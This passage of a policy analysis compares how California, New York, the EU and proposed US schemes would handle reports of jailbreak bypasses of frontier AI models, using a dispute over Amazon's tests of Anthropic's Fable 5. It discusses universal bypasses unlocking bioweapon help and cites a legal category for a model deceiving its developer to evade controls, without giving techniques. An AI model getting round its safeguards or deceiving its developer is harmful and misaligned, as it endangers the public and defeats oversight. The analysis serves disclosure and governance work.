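An ordinary licensing system would give a developer more protection than the current arrangement, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and some way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement "opaque, almost vibes-based" in a Politico interview that PYMNTS quotes. He thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems because it hadn't hired the experts or prepared. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly criticised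 a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies. A developer with a newly reported bypass therefore has to guess whether officials will see it as routine or as a reason to stop a release.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it stops UK AISI from testing models before launch, developers will lose some of their best warnings about bypasses at the stage when a fix disrupts the fewest people.

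### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, so it was in force when Amazon tested Fable 5. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

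The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Those three are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In a bypass the user tricks the model, so the fourth kind doesn't fit either. Anthropic therefore had no duty to report Amazon's finding to California.

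Under the act, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This test is stricter than Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other AI models, because the baseline is what somebody could find without any such model. It also avoids the circular comparisons that the CJS scale allows.

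The bill requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for "a frontier developer or a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, according to the bill's summary, which the law firm Sidley reproduces. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

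These provisions don't exclude competitors, so Amazon could probably have used the form. But it would have struggled to explain why its finding qualified. The office must review reports that developers file, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The office can't order a developer to withdraw a model. The state can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, so a report could still reach officials with much greater powers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. The penalty for breaking a framework gives California some indirect power over bypasses, because a developer whose framework promised to investigate every serious bypass could be in violation if it ignored one.

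These limited powers fit what the legislature wanted. In the act's opening findings, reprinted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it set out to create "more transparency" and left the rest partly to developers "taking due care". The transparency is mostly toward the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, and that the act doesn't apply until January 1, 2027. The rewritten version repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one, according to the official text from the New York State Senate.

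The original act counted "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A universal bypass that unlocked help with biological weapons could well have met that test before anyone was hurt. The final version largely follows California's definitions instead, so the same bypass probably won't be reportable. Hochul had complained that the first bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism was fair, because the old wording didn't say how bad a failure had to be, but New York could have fixed that by setting a severity threshold.

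New York's amended RAISE Act keeps a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. They also require reports to contain the same information and share a definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the laws). In New York, members of the public can also report incidents to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

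The office may pass reports on. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the reports are exempt from public disclosure, but from 2028 the office must publish anonymized totals each year. A developer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The rewritten act no longer bans releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The department has broad power to write rules, which it could use to explain how developers should treat a near miss.

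### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives an authority the clearest way to impose a restriction in response to a complaint, but a bypass alone still doesn't trigger a duty to report. The act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Amazon's tests caused none of these.

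A voluntary code of practice also sets deadlines for signatories to make a first report: two days for serious disruption to infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

Two other parts of the code are more relevant to bypasses. One calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking. The other requires signatories to file a report on each model's risks and update it if an event, such as a near miss, seriously undermines their case that those risks are acceptable. A universal bypass for bioweapons could qualify, and the AI Office would then learn of it through the updated report. However, the developer is the first to judge whether its case has been undermined, so it could choose the answer that suits it.

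Article 89 lets "downstream providers", companies whose products contain an AI model, complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the act. The complaint must describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the developer violated them. Amazon sells products that use Claude, so it could probably complain about Anthropic if it offered those products in Europe. It is less clear whether a pure rival such as OpenAI could. The definition includes companies that build products on their own models, so a literal reading would let OpenAI complain about Claude, but the legislators more likely had Anthropic's business customers in mind.

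A complaint about a bypass would also have to allege a violation, namely that the developer had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, for instance by ignoring a serious bypass for months. Showing that a bypass exists wouldn't be enough, since no developer can prevent every one.

The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. If the tests raise serious, well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process would be much slower than the one-day sequence in Washington, which is a disadvantage if attackers already have the bypass. But the act lets the Commission test a disputed claim before intervening, which would have helped Anthropic in June.

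### Proposals for a standing process in Washington

The idea of a single US government office to receive such warnings predates the Fable 5 dispute. In June 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapted coordinated disclosure from software to dangerous AI abilities. Under its plan, Congress would appoint a coordinator inside the government. Developers and outside researchers would report their findings to the coordinator, some voluntarily and others because the law required it. The coordinator would then pass the important reports to groups of agencies responsible for each kind of risk. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the public heard.

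In one of their examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking. Agencies then work with the developer to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure first. Project Glasswing and GOLD EAGLE later did something similar.

O'Brien and colleagues focused mainly on what models can do, while a bypass changes who can make a model do it. Their system would need some adjustment to handle bypasses, because a model's abilities are fairly stable after release, whereas a bypass may appear on any day and disappear after a fix. They also relied partly on mandatory reporting, and wanted Congress to strengthen the duties in a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked.

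Many of the experts interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague reporting duty can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to report too little because they fear that the legal protections won't cover a report. Over-reporting would be an acute problem for bypasses, which are so common that a law requiring companies to report every one would make the serious ones hard to find. A duty limited to the top levels of a severity scale would be more workable, provided that developers didn't do all the scoring.

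The CNAS plan deals directly with bypasses. Under it, CAISI and the NSA would test and grade reports, coordinate what other parts of the government are told, and authorize public disclosure.

The weakest part of the plan is having officials authorize disclosure. They can decide when to publish their own findings, but CNAS cites no power that would let them stop an independent researcher from publishing. Trying to do so would raise the same free-speech problems as the export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Researchers who expected to need permission might also avoid the agencies.

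The choice of the NSA and CAISI is also open to question. The NSA had reportedly argued for emergency controls before Fable 5's release, and as an intelligence agency it may have its own uses for a bypass of a rival country's models. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who signed the June order. But both agencies have the expertise and the classified information, and building an independent body with both would take years. Publishing CAISI's grade and a short explanation, without the prompts, would at least let outsiders see when political officials overruled the testers.

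### Reports from rivals

A company can now damage a competitor more by warning the government about it than by running most advertising campaigns. When Amazon called the White House, its large stake in Anthropic gave it a reason not to harm Anthropic, but the next company to call may have no such stake.

None of the published rules excludes a report because it comes from a competitor. Such an exclusion would make the rules worse, since competitors have the skill and computing power to find serious bypasses. Existing law does little, though, about selective or exaggerated reports. Knowingly telling federal officials a material falsehood is a crime, but a rival can describe a real bypass accurately and leave out that its own model has the same weakness.

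Antitrust law wouldn't help the reported developer much either. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that petition the government for action, even when they want to hurt a competitor, unless the petition is a sham. California's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only what developers say about risk from their own models. Because both states keep incident reports out of public records, a developer might never learn exactly what a competitor said about it.

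The testing that CNAS recommends would be the best protection, because officials wouldn't have to work out anyone's motive. If CAISI reproduced the bypass and tried it on every major model, it would learn whether the claim was true and whether the reporter's own product was vulnerable. The tests would screen out false or trivial reports, but not a serious report from a company that hoped to profit. The main difficulty is time. In June officials acted within about a day, and CNAS doesn't say what they should do while the tests are running.

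Stricter rules could also discourage honest finders. A penalty for mistaken reports would deter a researcher who wasn't sure how serious a bypass was. Anonymous reporting protects people who fear a lawsuit, but it would also let a competitor hide its identity. The receiving office could instead learn who the reporter is and not tell the developer. It could also ask every reporter to declare any commercial interest and to say when they told the developer about the bypass, or why they hadn't. CNAS doesn't propose either question, but answering them would take an honest finder a few minutes, and Amazon could have answered both on June 11.
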